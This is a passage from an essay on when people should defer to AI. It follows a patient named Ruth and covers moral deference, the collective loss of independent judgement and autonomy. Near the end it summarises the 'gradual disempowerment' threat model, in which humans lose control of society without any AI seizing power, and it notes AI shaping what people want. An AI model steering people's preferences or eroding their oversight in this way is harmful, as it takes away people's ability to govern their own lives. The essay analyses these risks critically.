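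A track record also has limits when a system is more capable than its judges, because it covers only questions whose answers people could eventually establish. Ruth must then assume that the system will be as accurate and honest on questions where nobody can catch a mistake. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) takes the view that AI outputs can be justified without understanding, as long as the system reliably tracks the truth. But it also says that AI systems may come to pursue knowledge without sustained human input. People would then have fewer opportunities to confirm that reliability themselves.

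### True beliefs without understanding

Lange borrows the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, which makes authority relative to a goal. A source may be an authority for someone who wants a correct answer but not for someone who wants to understand it.

Suppose the chatbot advises Ruth to postpone the operation because she has no weakness in her legs. If she remembers the advice but not the reason, she may go on waiting after her left foot starts to drag. Understanding the reason is therefore useful even to a patient who only wants to get better, because she can then recognize when the advice no longer applies and go to a doctor.

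*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that working with AI can weaken people's reflective knowledge, roughly the knowledge they have when they grasp the reasons for a belief, but that it will also bring benefits if people adopt the right norms for using it. Ruth can defer and still understand, because she can accept the chatbot's answer and then ask it to explain the reasons. But nobody has time to understand everything. If she spends the evening learning about discs, she has less time to think about the job, where her own judgement matters more.

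### Moral and personal questions

Some people would extend deference to questions about how to live. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* takes its title from a joke of 2024 about "Claude Boys", teenagers who constantly ask Claude what to do. Some people then adopted the identity themselves, at least as a performance. The essay sets out four arguments for deferring to AI before rejecting them:

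- People care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones, and neglect future generations.
- Human moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes and are unreliable in complex societies.
- People acting separately fail to solve shared problems such as climate change.
- People often fail to get what they themselves want, for example by eating too much or choosing the wrong partner.

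The essay's main reply is that a good life is a practice of "self-authorship", not just a set of good outcomes. People develop judgement by making choices and mistakes, so a life in which a machine made every choice correctly would still lack something important. The essay adds that some goods, such as love of one's family and concern for strangers, can't be measured on a single scale. If an AI shapes what people want, their satisfaction is also poor evidence that it has chosen well for them.

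This reply is much more convincing about the job than about the operation. Ruth would gain little as a person by choosing the wrong treatment and learning from it. Raz allowed for such differences by limiting authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a career or a partner often falls outside that limit, because part of the value of the choice to people is that they make it themselves.

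Self-authorship is also a weaker defence when other people are harmed. If Ruth is about to do something cruel and an AI could reliably warn her, the victim has little reason to care that Ruth is developing her own judgement. The arguments about scale and shared problems are therefore harder to dismiss than the one about people's own preferences.

Many philosophers think something is wrong with moral deference. Alison Hills describes a woman who likes eating meat but decides that it is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. If the friend is right, the woman has a true belief and may act well. But she can't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out what follows for eggs or leather, and she isn't responding to whatever makes it wrong. The same objection applies to deferring to a machine on moral questions, even if the machine is always right.

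A more basic difficulty is that nobody can compile an AI's track record on moral questions without an agreed standard for judging its answers. Researchers could test whether the AI predicts the consequences of an action or spots inconsistencies in a person's views. They could even test whether it predicts what Ruth would conclude after a month of reflection, but if she spent that month talking to the AI, those conversations might have helped make the prediction come true.

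People seem to treat moral questions somewhat differently from other questions. A user study in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) found that trust in automation was a main factor in whether people treated AI as an authority, but that their moral attitudes also affected deference in ethically sensitive situations. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how such differences could erode. Someone might accept a moral reason from an AI, then reflect less critically on such reasons, and eventually find that her moral commitments have changed. Researchers have yet to show how often this happens.

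### Choosing to defer

Ruth might decide, after careful thought, to follow a machine's medical advice from now on. That decision could express her values. People often govern themselves by restricting their later choices, for example by asking a friend to hide their cigarettes. Whether her decision remains autonomous depends on what she knows, how much control she hands over and whether she can take it back.

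To be informed, she needs a fair idea of how reliable the system is on this kind of question, who controls it and what they want, but she doesn't need to know how it works. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was much less persuasive when people saw its instructions, which suggests that many of those who didn't see them would not have endorsed its influence if they had.

Ruth should also defer to the AI only in a particular domain. A person who lets an AI choose her medicines can still decide what she wants to do with her health. If she also lets it choose her friends, work and political opinions, she defers as broadly as Hill's Deferential Wife, even if the AI is right each time. This limit is hard to keep, because even the advice about the operation depends partly on how much pain Ruth is willing to bear. She could ask the chatbot for the likely results of each option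 without asking for a recommendation.

Finally, Ruth should be able to change her mind, which means being able to manage without the system as well as being allowed to stop using it. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because he would use his freedom to give up all future freedom. Following a chatbot is nothing like slavery, but it can become hard to stop even if nobody forbids it. Ruth might no longer know a doctor she trusts, or might be too out of practice to make decisions alone. She could test this by going without the system for a month and seeing whether she could still make the decisions that matter to her.

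Ruth seems to lose little autonomy by making an informed, limited and revocable choice to defer about her back, and less pain would give her more freedom to do what she values. If she left the firm simply because the chatbot told her to, she would have handed over a decision about what she values. She could still make the decision her own by considering the chatbot's reasons and agreeing with them.

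### When everyone defers

Even if each person has good reasons to defer, a society in which everyone defers to the same system can be worse at finding the truth. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all adopt the answer of one AI that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the AI is.

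Real people's mistakes aren't independent, because they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools, so the loss would be smaller than in this example. It could also be worth accepting, because Ruth has no group of 100 independent advisers for most of her daily questions, and one good AI is better than her own guess.

But people also need disagreement to discover mistakes. If some surgeons recommend an operation and others advise waiting, researchers can compare their patients' outcomes. If every patient follows the same AI's advice to wait, people may never learn that the operation would have helped.

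*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of a "monoculture of advice", and of a loop in which people learn from AI models that have learned from people. Developers can keep AI-written text out of their training data, but this doesn't restore the independence of people whose views already come from AI. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models such a loop mathematically. In the model, knowledge can improve, reach a stable balance, or become poorer and less diverse, depending on how much people rely on AI. The model shows that a decline is possible, but it doesn't show how close any real society is to one.

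Political decisions raise a further problem, because people may value reaching an agreement together as well as getting the right answer. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that if an AI produces a consensus without public deliberation, citizens miss the learning that makes an agreement valuable and gives them reason to regard it as binding. It recommends that AI systems offer several options rather than one, and that people be free not to use these systems.

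That freedom may be hard to keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. A state that needs educated workers and willing taxpayers has a reason to look after them, and this reason weakens if machines do most of the work and provide most of the revenue.

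Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas needed people to spread them and an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep harmful ideas alive without human followers and produce new ones faster than people learn to recognise them. People who relied on AI for news, advice and friendship would learn of these changes largely from the systems causing them.

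Competition could also make deference less voluntary. Suppose Ruth insists on reviewing every important decision that her company's AI makes. A rival that trusts its AI completely can act faster and charge less, so she may have to give up her reviews or lose her customers. Each firm would be choosing to defer, but none could easily stop. Kulveit and colleagues think regulation might not solve this, because companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

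Their argument is about incentives, and it doesn't establish how strong these incentives will be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. AI might not keep progressing if a society that had lost much of its competence could no longer maintain the industries that AI needs. Deference is also not the only way people could lose influence, since those who checked every claim for themselves could still lose it if machines took over their work.

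AI can also help people correct errors, as it did when it exposed mistakes in the published classification of finite simple groups. To keep that benefit without everyone depending on the same system, hospitals could use systems from different developers and publish their patients' outcomes, and doctors could record their own diagnosis before seeing the machine's. These measures would preserve some independent judgement, but they take time and money, and a hospital whose competitors had dropped them would be under pressure to drop them too.
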